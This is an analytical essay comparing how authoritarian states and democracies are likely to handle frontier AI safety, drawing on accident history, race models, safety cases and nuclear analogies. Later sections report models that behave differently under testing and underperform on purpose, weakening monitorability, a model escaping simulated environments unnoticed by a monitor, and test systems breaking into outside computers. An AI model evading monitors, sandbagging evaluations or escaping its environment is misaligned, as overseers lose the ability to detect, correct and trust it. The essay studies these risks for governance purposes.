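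Research on high-reliability organisations puts more weight on the staff. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, argues that in high-risk uses an AI system and the people running it must together work as a high-reliability organisation. Frontier developers would find that standard hard to meet. The Berkeley researchers wrote that people in such organisations know almost everything technical about what they are doing, and AI developers do not understand their models nearly that well. The Space Shuttle, as Dulac and colleagues describe it, is a closer match for frontier AI development. It had just over 4,000 components whose failure could contribute to the loss of the vehicle, and NASA flew it with more than 3,000 waivers among them for problems it had not fully resolved.

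Perrow's theory gives no reason to expect normal accidents to be more common under authoritarian rule. But *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that he distinguished them from disasters that were not inevitable and came from serious management failures. Politics could affect management, because high reliability depends on junior people who report anomalies and stop work, and they are less likely to do either if they are afraid.

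### Six causes and their counterparts in AI

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare AI companies with the American organisations behind Three Mile Island, the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of Challenger and means that people who repeatedly break a safety norm without disaster come to regard the breach as normal. The researchers chose these cases because investigators had documented them well, and they acknowledge that the cases show how organisations drift towards failure but not how often.

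The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the standard example of **pressure to meet a deadline**. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. They had seen damaged seals after earlier flights, but each safe return had made the damage look more acceptable. The programme was behind schedule, and managers in effect asked the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, then overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

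In an AI company, the equivalent is a testing team that has to prove a model is dangerous to get another month before release. Outsiders could look for testing periods that shrink when a rival releases a product, or for a company that relaxes its own safety threshold just as a model is about to cross it. This cause does not depend on the political system. American and Chinese companies both compete for customers and investors, and Chinese companies also have national targets to meet. The Chinese government can add a political deadline, but it could also order all its developers to slow down at once, which would be harder for the US government.

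**Failure to report bad news to superiors** made a Chinese chemical accident much worse in 2005. An explosion at a state-owned plant in Jilin released about 100 tonnes of benzene and related chemicals into the Songhua River, and the plant's managers denied there was any pollution. Officials at the national environment agency later complained that the province had told them nothing for five days. Downstream, the city of Harbin told residents it was cutting off their water for pipe maintenance, and only later admitted the real reason.

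NASA had the same problem on a smaller scale, since the senior officials who gave final approval to launch Challenger did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected. Barkett and colleagues see a similar danger in AI companies, where safety researchers, product teams and executives work in separate groups with different incentives. The best evidence would be the time between an employee first noticing a failure and someone with the power to act hearing of it, which investigators could work out from internal messages after an incident.

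The political system probably makes little difference to that delay inside a company, but it matters more between the company and the government. Chinese officials continued to hide outbreaks even after SARS, and they could also hide AI incidents.

**A regulator that depends on the producer** contributed to the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The aircraft's software pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing employees acting for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had done much of the safety analysis, and FAA managers had overruled their own engineers, who had concerns about the certification.

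AI developers face even less independent checking. They write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that even when outside testers see private information, developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the testers' work. One sign of independence would be that a regulator or outside tester had delayed a release, or published a damaging finding against the developer's wishes.

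Regulators in democracies can also lack independence, as Fukushima showed, but the problem takes a different form in an authoritarian state. The Soviet state designed, built, operated and inspected the reactor at Chernobyl. Chinese AI companies are mostly private, and officials have the power to close any of them. But the regulator answers to the same party leaders who want China to lead in AI, and no independent court or legislature exists to support an inspector who threatens that goal.

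Of these causes, the **punishment of people who report hazards** depends most on the political system. After Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, told the presidential commission on Challenger that he had opposed the launch, the company demoted him. When members of Congress threatened its contracts, Thiokol reinstated him and put him in charge of redesigning the boosters. In Wuhan, police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new illness. They withdrew the reprimand in March, after he had died of Covid and there had been an exceptional burst of public anger at the government.

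Employers and officials retaliated in both countries. But McDonald could turn to a legislature, a press and a public inquiry, which authoritarian states restrict by definition. AI researchers in California who think their company is hiding a dangerous result can go to a journalist or a senator, and some have, but researchers in Hangzhou would take a much greater personal risk by doing so. A long period without public complaints from staff at Chinese AI companies would therefore be weak evidence that they had nothing to complain about. Better evidence would be whether employees who object in public still work in the industry a few years later.

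**Enforcement by short campaigns** is common in Chinese mining. After a disaster, officials close mines and send inspectors everywhere. In June 2026, the month after the Liushenyu explosion, Chinese coal output was 9.7 percent lower than a year earlier. The pressure fades once attention moves on, so owners learn to follow the rules for as long as a campaign lasts. American officials also react to disasters, but they sometimes make the new measures permanent. Federal inspectors began a programme of surprise visits after the Upper Big Branch explosion in 2010 and were still making them more than a decade later.

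Enforcement campaigns work even less well on AI than on mines, because a developer can change a model's safeguards in an afternoon, while a mine owner needs time and money to remove a ventilation system after the inspectors leave. If officials were relying on campaigns, penalties would come in bursts, perhaps before major political events, and testers would find that models became less safe between bursts. Authoritarian governments are more prone to this pattern because they face fewer of the lawsuits and follow-up news reports that keep inspectors working between disasters. Chinese aviation is an exception, because regulators supervise it steadily.

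**Failure to share lessons between sites** preceded both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the instruments much as operators at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but because of confusion and commercial caution, it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. In the Soviet Union, a 1975 accident at a reactor near Leningrad exposed weaknesses in the Chernobyl design, but staff at Chernobyl never learned its causes because Soviet institutions kept them secret.

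AI companies have commercial reasons to hide a failure from rivals, and governments may add national security reasons. Some companies do publish their failures. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which AI systems under test escaped and broke into another company's computers. Concealment would be contributing to accidents if a second developer suffered a failure that the first had already understood. American power companies responded to Three Mile Island by founding an institute that inspects plants and circulates reports of accidents and near misses. They could do this without waiting for the government, whereas authoritarian states are wary of organisations they do not control.

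### Whether the side slightly behind takes the greatest risks

Drexel and Kelley argued that a challenger usually accepts more risk than the leader. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who dread falling behind might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control, meaning that an AI system would act against its operators' intentions and they could not readily stop it. Chinese developers trail by several months, so this reasoning would make them the more dangerous ones. Formal models of technology races support Drexel and Kelley's claim only under certain conditions.

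*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a race to build AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

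Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. To win, the second team must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, and it then succeeds with probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The leader is secure as long as the second team gains nothing by overtaking it:

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which gives s ≤ Δ/e

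The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition. With enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20 percent risk of disaster. If the gap shrinks to 0.2, its safety level falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60 percent. So a close pursuer is dangerous in this model mainly because it pushes the leader to take risks. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams cut safety the most, but the strongest team still wins. The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, although in reality a company in fifth place can have an accident too.

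*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can use a risky technology immediately or wait until they know how to make it safer. A state that is behind cuts corners if it is highly hostile to the leader and close enough to have a real chance of winning. If it is only moderately hostile, or far behind, it holds back until it catches up. These results come closest to supporting the claim about China, because they describe a frustrated but capable challenger. They also imply that such a challenger may become more careful once it catches up.

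The newest models of AI races differ on how much it matters if the side that is behind keeps racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Near parity, both tend to race. When one has a clear lead and fears catastrophe enough, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern between two firms, but in its model the danger depends only on how far the more capable firm has outrun safety research, so the other firm can race without adding to the danger until it catches up. That assumption suits a hazard that only the most advanced AI systems pose, but not ordinary carelessness with a system that is already dangerous.

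Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the idea on pairs of volunteers. Each player chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often. The evidence for this is thin, because the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another, and the researchers found it in an exploratory search after their preregistered predictions failed. The opponent's previous move was a better predictor than being behind, with players choosing the unsafe move more often after their opponent had chosen it.

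All of these models assume that someone can win. Writers in Lawfare object that AI competition has no finish line, and that rivals copy advances so quickly that one developer's progress often speeds up the others. If these writers are right, a developer a few months behind has less reason to take risks, since it will probably have equivalent technology soon. But many executives and officials believe they are in a race, and they act on that belief.

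American export controls also leave Chinese developers short of advanced chips. Safety testing uses the same chips and engineers as training, so a month of tests sets back a company with few chips more than one with many. But a shortage also slows a company down, and a developer seven months behind can learn from problems that others have already found. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model both speed and safety as uses of scarce resources. They find that giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of disaster once it arrives, depending on the number of firms. Restricting chips could therefore slow Chinese developers without making them safer.

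In the same model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. China fits that description well because dozens of developers there compete for a limited supply of chips. They may feel more pressure from one another than from OpenAI.

The race argument does not depend on authoritarian rule. Meta and xAI also trail the leading American companies, and the same models would predict risk-taking by them if they thought they could catch up. If China took the lead, the race argument would give forecasters more reason to worry about reckless American developers, but China's accident record would give them no reason to change their forecasts.

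### Private developers and state-run plants

The best reply to a forecast based on these causes is that Chinese AI companies are very different from the organisations in the accident record. Operators at Chernobyl did not know about a dangerous flaw in their reactor's control rods because the institutes that designed the reactor had not properly explained the flaw to them. At DeepSeek or Moonshot, the engineers who run a new model are largely the people who built it, and they can speak to a founder without going through a ministry. These companies are also unlike a village chemical works with untrained staff and no money for repairs. They publish research, their engineers can move to a rival, and users around the world test their products every day.

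The argument from private ownership is the weakest part of this reply. Private companies ran the plants at Bhopal, Fukushima and Texas City. Within China, state companies dominate the two industries with good records, aviation and nuclear power, while many of the worst accidents happened at small private mines and chemical firms. Scale and foreign scrutiny probably explain more of that difference than ownership does, but the Chinese record offers little support for the claim that private firms are safer.

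The other features matter more, and they affect the six causes unequally:

| Cause | Effect of mobile staff, published research and foreign users |
|---|---|
| Pressure from deadlines and rivals | Little or none. A late model can cost a company its users. |
| Bad news that does not travel upward | Weaker inside a small company, but unchanged between the company and the government |
| Dependent regulator | Weaker after release, when foreigners can test the model themselves |
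| Punishment of people who report | Weaker for complaints to a manager, but unchanged for complaints to the press or foreigners |
| Enforcement by campaign | Somewhat weaker, since users notice unsafe models between campaigns |
| Failure to share lessons | Much weaker for technical findings, but not for embarrassing incidents |

Staff mobility gives a manager a reason to listen to an engineer who disagrees about a test, because she can take her skills to a competitor. But a new employer cannot protect her from the police if she gives the test results to a foreign newspaper. Foreign testing is also limited, because it begins only when a company releases its model.

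The reply therefore does not rule out two kinds of cause. Competitive pressure affects the United States as much as China, so it cannot justify a worse forecast for China. Fear of telling outsiders and officials' concealment of failures from Beijing or the public depend on the political system, but they affect how long a failure lasts and how far it spreads more than whether it happens. This supports the narrower claim from the physical record, that authoritarian states respond worse to accidents, more than it supports the claim that their engineers cause more of them.

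This reply would be much weaker if Beijing moved its best developers into a secret state programme. Staff could no longer leave freely or publish, foreigners could not test the programme's models, and its managers would report to officials with targets to meet. The reply is already weak for North Korea, where any laboratory running a stolen model would belong to the state and its staff could not resign or complain.

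## How AI models differ from reactors, plants and laboratories

The same bad habit can cause very different failures at a chemical company and an AI company. Six differences between AI models and physical facilities affect predictions of how much harm to expect in any country and how much worse an authoritarian state will do than a democracy. The table shows whether each prediction is likely to be too high or too low when based on physical accidents.

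| Difference | Harm expected in any country | Authoritarian states compared with democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can calculate when a model is safe | Less certain | Less certain |
| Nobody can recall released weights | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic about how they respond to a faulty release |
| AI changes faster than an accident record can form | Less certain | Less certain |
| Harm may fall abroad | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic |
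| Models may behave differently when tested | Too optimistic | Too optimistic where the forecast relies on foreign testing |
| Failures may be invisible | Too optimistic | Depends on whether openness helps people find them |

### What engineers can calculate

Physicists can calculate much of what makes a reactor dangerous. In the pressurised-water reactors that China mostly runs, hotter water slows the chain reaction, and engineers know by how much. Physicists could also calculate how boiling water sped up the reaction in the Chernobyl design.

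Where engineers cannot calculate a firm limit, they estimate a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's analysts started from an unwanted event, such as a damaged core, and worked back through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If a cooling pump and its backup each fail to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. The generator failures at Fukushima were not independent, because one tsunami disabled most of the backup generators.

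The method works only if analysts can list the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, think nobody can do this for frontier AI. Models have too many uses, operate in open-ended surroundings, and make mistakes that can look like correct answers. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, add that developers have no blueprint, because an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well and nobody chooses what each number does. Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and submarine operations, and found that all five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the worst events. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust,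 quantified assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

Nobody knows which rules would make an AI model safe, which weakens both the good and the bad parts of China's industrial record as evidence about AI. In mining, engineers have known since the nineteenth century that methane explodes and that ventilation prevents it. The disasters at Xiangshui and Liushenyu are evidence that some Chinese companies break known rules, and the record of Chinese airlines is evidence that others follow them. But an AI developer could follow every existing rule and still fail. How well a country's companies follow rules remains a fair guide to the parts of handling AI that people do understand, such as controlling who can copy the weights.

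### Whether safety cases suit frontier AI

AI developers have tried to borrow the safety case from older industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain formally introduced it for nuclear power in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) helped bring the idea to AI. It stresses that a developer has to argue that its system is safe enough, not just show that it ran the best available tests.

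*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arguments a developer can make: that the model cannot cause the harm, that it could but controls prevent it, or that it could but will not. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it gets harder to make as models improve.

The sharpest criticism of these documents comes from specialists in safety engineering. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but not most of the method. Aircraft makers test how an engine copes with a bird strike, but the engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. In the three researchers' view, AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a model on the grounds that the developer's tests found nothing wrong. They want a record that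 begins before training and continues until the developer retires the system. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) added support for this in October 2026, when it warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models.

Other critics doubt the method itself. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases distort judgement and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk. Touzet and colleagues cite a related objection from the engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks that people who set out to prove a system safe overlook signs that it isn't, and should try to prove it unsafe instead. The loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, gives her objection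 some support. It caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had treated the work as paperwork and assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

If a safety case depends on 20 independent claims, each with a 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is 82 percent (0.99^20). For the overall chance to reach 99 percent, each claim can have at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being false. Engineers can sometimes reach that level of confidence in a valve they have tested thousands of times, but AI developers have no comparable evidence for a claim about how a new model will behave.

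Developers accept that they are far from this standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company said the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because each level of capability brings new complexity. It also said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. That partly meets what Feakins and colleagues want. But there is still no theory of when a model is safe, and a longer record of careful decisions cannot replace one. For now, a safety case is better evidence of a developer's diligence than of its model's safety.

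A safety case also needs a reviewer who can reject it. American companies that judge their own work would be unlikely to reject one, as would a Chinese regulator that answers to the party's leaders.

### Copies, speed and distance

A reactor accident starts in one place, so the authorities can evacuate people nearby, whereas a flaw in an open-weight model exists wherever someone has a copy. Bengio and colleagues explain that websites can take down a model they host, which deters casual users, but the developer cannot force people who already have copies to install a corrected version. They add that companies that build products on the model inherit its flaws. Klyman and Piliero argue in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that the spread of nuclear technology is easier to detect than the spread of AI models, since other countries can usually notice when a state ships reactors, centrifuges or scientists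 across a border.

So one faulty release could do far more harm than one faulty plant. Copying also affects the comparison between political systems. The strongest evidence against authoritarian states is that they respond badly to accidents. When a company runs a model on its own servers, a quick and honest response can still prevent most of the harm, because the company can switch the model off. After an open-weight release, even the most honest government can only warn people and help them protect themselves. The decision to release then matters more than the response, and the accident record gives much less reason to think authoritarian states are worse at such decisions. This applies most to China, where many developers publish their models' weights.

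Failures of AI models are more likely to happen together than explosions at separate plants. Bengio and colleagues warn that a few models now support applications in medicine, finance, education and other fields, so a single fault can affect all of them at once. Years with few accidents would therefore be weak evidence about the chance of one very large one.

AI models change so quickly that much of their safety record may not apply to current models. The clean record of a dozen Chinese developers over three years is consistent with a risk as high as about 8 percent per developer per year, but only if a model from three years ago counts as evidence about today's. If only the past year's models are similar enough to count, the risk could be as high as 22 percent, and if only the past six months count, 39 percent. Reactors run for decades, so their record grows every year, whereas old models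 drop out of the relevant AI record as fast as developers add new ones. A forecaster could wait ten years and still have only a year of relevant experience. This makes forecasts less certain for every country, and forecasters must rely more on what they know about the organisations themselves.

People outside the country that made a model may suffer most of the harm it does. Elections and lawsuits hold companies to account best when the victims live where the decisions are made. After the Bhopal gas leak, an American court sent the lawsuits against Union Carbide to India, where the company settled for $470 million in 1989. Congress responded to the disaster by making companies disclose the dangerous chemicals they held, but largely because Americans feared a similar accident at home. If an American model helped criminals empty bank accounts in Brazil, American voters would have little reason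 to demand reform. Democracies would then lose part of their advantage over authoritarian states, and both would have less reason to be careful.

Klyman and Piliero propose a rule for AI based on the treaty that governs outer space, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do there. They suggest the rule might change the behaviour of "nations like China", and they quote Drexel and Kelley's phrase about flirting with catastrophe. It would also put pressure on the US government, but only if victims could trace the harm to a particular model.

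### How researchers use the nuclear analogy

Much of the argument about authoritarian states begins with Chernobyl, but AI researchers use nuclear comparisons for other purposes too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them by subject: the early years of a powerful new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

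The analogy is weakest as a template for oversight. Many writers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most works that examine the idea stress its limits. Inspectors can count and weigh uranium, but software is easy to hide and copy. Private companies lead AI development, the technology changes faster than nuclear technology, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

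Hatz defends other uses of the analogy because they don't require the two technologies to be alike. Researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence and then work out where those concepts fail for AI. They can also learn from past mistakes. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Some researchers conclude that rivals will also reject an AI agreement that makes one country's lead permanent. Researchers can also cite the plan to show that bold proposals for AI are not absurd, since governments seriously discussed it.

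Predicting accidents from these comparisons is harder than drawing governance lessons from them. Hatz looked for works on governance, so her review does not test such predictions, but her reasoning suggests that they are fragile. An estimate of how often Chinese AI companies will have accidents, drawn from Soviet reactors, becomes less reliable with each difference between nuclear technology and AI, while a lesson about failed diplomacy can hold despite many of them. The works on safety regulation come closest to being useful for forecasting, and Hatz describes them as quite optimistic. They recommend independent oversight, incident reporting and a strong safety culture, which all depend more on how people behave than on the technology. That fits the view that the causes of accidents transfer from older industries to AI better than the accident rates do.

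In a history of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, Ding found that countries can share complex safety technology only if they trust each other and work closely together, because each side risks revealing secrets. So even if someone developed AI safety methods as good as those Chinese airlines learned from American experts, American companies might be unable to share them with China without revealing how their best models work.

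### Models that pass tests they should fail

Physical products can also behave differently in tests than in normal use. Volkswagen's engineers programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly until it ended. Regulators in Europe and the United States missed this for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found higher emissions when they measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads, and US regulators exposed the deception in 2015.

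Volkswagen's engineers knew what they had done, so any of them could have told a journalist. An AI model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without its developers intending or noticing it, and then nobody at the company could leak it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish the two, and that in experiments some performed worse in tests than elsewhere, which could hide a dangerous ability.

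Tests can also miss faults that involve no deception. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

Tests before release can miss a lot, so developers also monitor models in use. Usually a second model reads the first one's actions and written reasoning. The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls a system "monitorable" to the extent that people can tell what it is doing from such evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring methods are new and that researchers poorly understand their limits.

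In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that some of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, drew on pre-release tests of frontier models and found some of these properties weakening faster than expected. Models can now solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, and they have become better at leaving things out of that reasoning when told to.

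*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings by 凤凰网科技, describes another experiment. Researchers told models to break out of simulated computer environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that required complicated steps. Monitoring is still useful, but AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

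Developers try to make up for weak safeguards by using several at once. This is also standard practice in hazardous industries, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI needs it because no single technique is reliable enough. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described such layers, from sealed test environments during research to monitoring after release. Three safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if they fail independently, but one in ten if they all share the same weakness. A monitor that is itself a language model could easily share a weakness with the model it checks, just as Fukushima's generators were all exposed to the same tsunami.

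These problems particularly affect forecasts for China, because foreign testing was one reason to compare its leading AI developers with its airlines. If models can pass tests they should fail, a pass from a foreign tester is weaker evidence of safety, and forecasts that rely on it are too optimistic. American models can also pass tests they should fail, but AISI can examine some of them before release, while it can examine Chinese models only afterwards.

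### Whether openness helps when nobody can see the failure

In Drexel and Kelley's account, the democratic advantage begins with a disaster that reporters and voters can see. An AI failure may produce nothing as detectable as the fallout that revealed the Chernobyl accident. Suppose a popular coding model leaves a subtle weakness in one of every thousand programs it writes. Criminals later break into some of those programs, and each victim blames an ordinary bug. Journalists would then have no story about the model and courts would have no case, so a free press and independent judges would not help.

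Investigators may also struggle to explain an AI failure after it becomes known. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. A court will find it hard to hold anyone responsible if it cannot establish why a model acted as it did.

The effect on the democratic advantage depends on the detection term in the reporting formula. The table shows how many failures each public would learn about if both countries had 1,000. It uses the reporting rates from the earlier chemical plant example, 75 percent of detected failures in the democracy and 40 percent in the authoritarian state.

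| Situation | Share detected in the democracy | Share detected in the authoritarian state | Known to the democracy's public | Known to the authoritarian state's public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | 80% | 75% | 600 | 300 |
| Hidden failures, equally hard to find in both | 4% | 4% | 30 | 16 |
| Hidden failures, with open scrutiny tripling detection | 12% | 4% | 90 | 16 |

When failures are visible, the public in the democracy learns of 300 more of them than the public in the authoritarian state. If failures are hidden and equally hard to find in both, the difference falls to 14, and both publics miss at least 97 percent of them. A forecast based on physical accidents would then greatly exaggerate the value of a free press, and so would be too pessimistic about authoritarian states compared with democracies.

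The best reply is that detection also depends on politics, as in the last row. An explosion is obvious, but a hidden fault is discovered only if someone searches for it, notices an odd result and insists that it matters. An employee who fears punishment can avoid trouble by not running the test or by deciding that the result was noise. Fear would then reduce the number of failures that people find, as well as the number they report. This could make an authoritarian system's disadvantage relatively greater for hidden faults than it was for explosions.

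Some evidence supports this reply. University researchers found Volkswagen's cheating, and a government institute with early access to models found that monitoring was getting weaker and published the results. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that independent researchers discovered an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the software service RubyGems months after it happened. In each case, outsiders found something that official inspectors or the public had missed, and they were free to publish it.

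The evidence about employees is weaker. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants. He wanted releases to have "layers of redundancy" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). His case shows that an insider in a democracy can publicly criticise a leading developer, but he was criticising how the company works, so it is not evidence that employees can find faults the company's own tests miss.

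Authoritarian states can obtain some of the same benefits. When a Chinese company releases a model's weights, researchers anywhere can study them, in some ways more closely than they can study an American model whose weights are private. Beijing could also order every developer to give state testers its models and records, without waiting for a court or a legislature. These testers might find a great deal, but they would face the same pressures as a mine inspector, and other developers could not learn from findings that stayed secret.

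The reply therefore restores part of the democratic advantage. In the last row of the table, open scrutiny uncovers three times as many hidden failures, but the democracy's public still never hears of 910 out of 1,000. Openness helps most with faults that people can find if they try. AISI's results suggest that many faults are still of this kind, since monitors caught almost all the complicated escapes. If models keep getting harder to monitor, more faults will be impossible for anyone to find, and forecasters will have less reason to expect democracies to handle AI better.

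## Whether a state's interest in control makes it careful

A government can have reasons to be careful that don't depend on elections or a free press. A ruling party that tolerates no rivals should not want to build an AI system it cannot control, even if its citizens would never learn that it had lost control. If China's leaders see this risk and can act to prevent it, they may handle the most dangerous AI systems better than the country's accident record suggests.

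### The party's own reason for caution

The physicist Max Tegmark argued in 2024 that Washington and Beijing would not need to trust each other to forbid their own companies to build uncontrollable AI, because a government that failed to do so would risk losing power to the AI. Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had similarly told Chinese officials that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would threaten their government's authority if someone built it in China.

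This could be true even if the party did not care about anyone else's safety. The argument also fits how the party treats powerful people and companies. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment describe how, between 2020 and 2022, officials halted a share sale by the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrecked a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. An American president who wanted to stop an AI company that quickly would have to get past the courts, Congress and the company's lobbyists.

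China has also banned a technology that weakened its control over money. In April 2021, Chinese miners supplied nearly half of the computing power behind Bitcoin. Beijing then outlawed mining, and researchers at Cambridge University estimated China's share at zero that July. By September the share was back to about a fifth, because some miners had resumed in secret. Training a frontier model requires a data centre far larger than a hidden Bitcoin mine, so a ban on large training runs would probably be easier to enforce.

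But leaders have a reason to ban a system only if they believe they can't control it. In DigiChina's *Forum*, writing about a meeting of the party's Politburo in April 2025, Johanna Costigan rejected the assumption that the party would never allow an uncontrollable superhuman intelligence. She thought policymakers seemed to tacitly favour artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. She expected Beijing to promote AGI and look for ways to govern it.

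Other contributors to the same forum disagreed about how worried Xi Jinping, China's leader, was at that meeting. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI noted that Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI, which was new language for the Chinese leadership, but he named no particular technology or danger. Helen Toner of Georgetown University saw little change from the party's earlier messages and found no mention of AGI. Most of Xi's remarks were about subjects other than risk. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the official account, introduces it as a call for Chinese superiority in AI and for better domestic chips and software.

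Xi became more specific in 2026. In January he told the Politburo to prepare for new risks from future industries, including technology getting out of control, ethical failures and misuse of data. The party journal Qiushi later published his remarks as *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Plan ahead for and develop future industries") (Xi, 2026). On 8 July he told a gathering of scientists that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was becoming increasingly apparent (translated in Tracking People's Daily, *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*). *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (Trivium China, 2026) argues that he had moved from believing that AI might go wrong to believing that it was going wrong.

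Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to the official English version of his speech, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he wanted AI to be "always under human control" and asked governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

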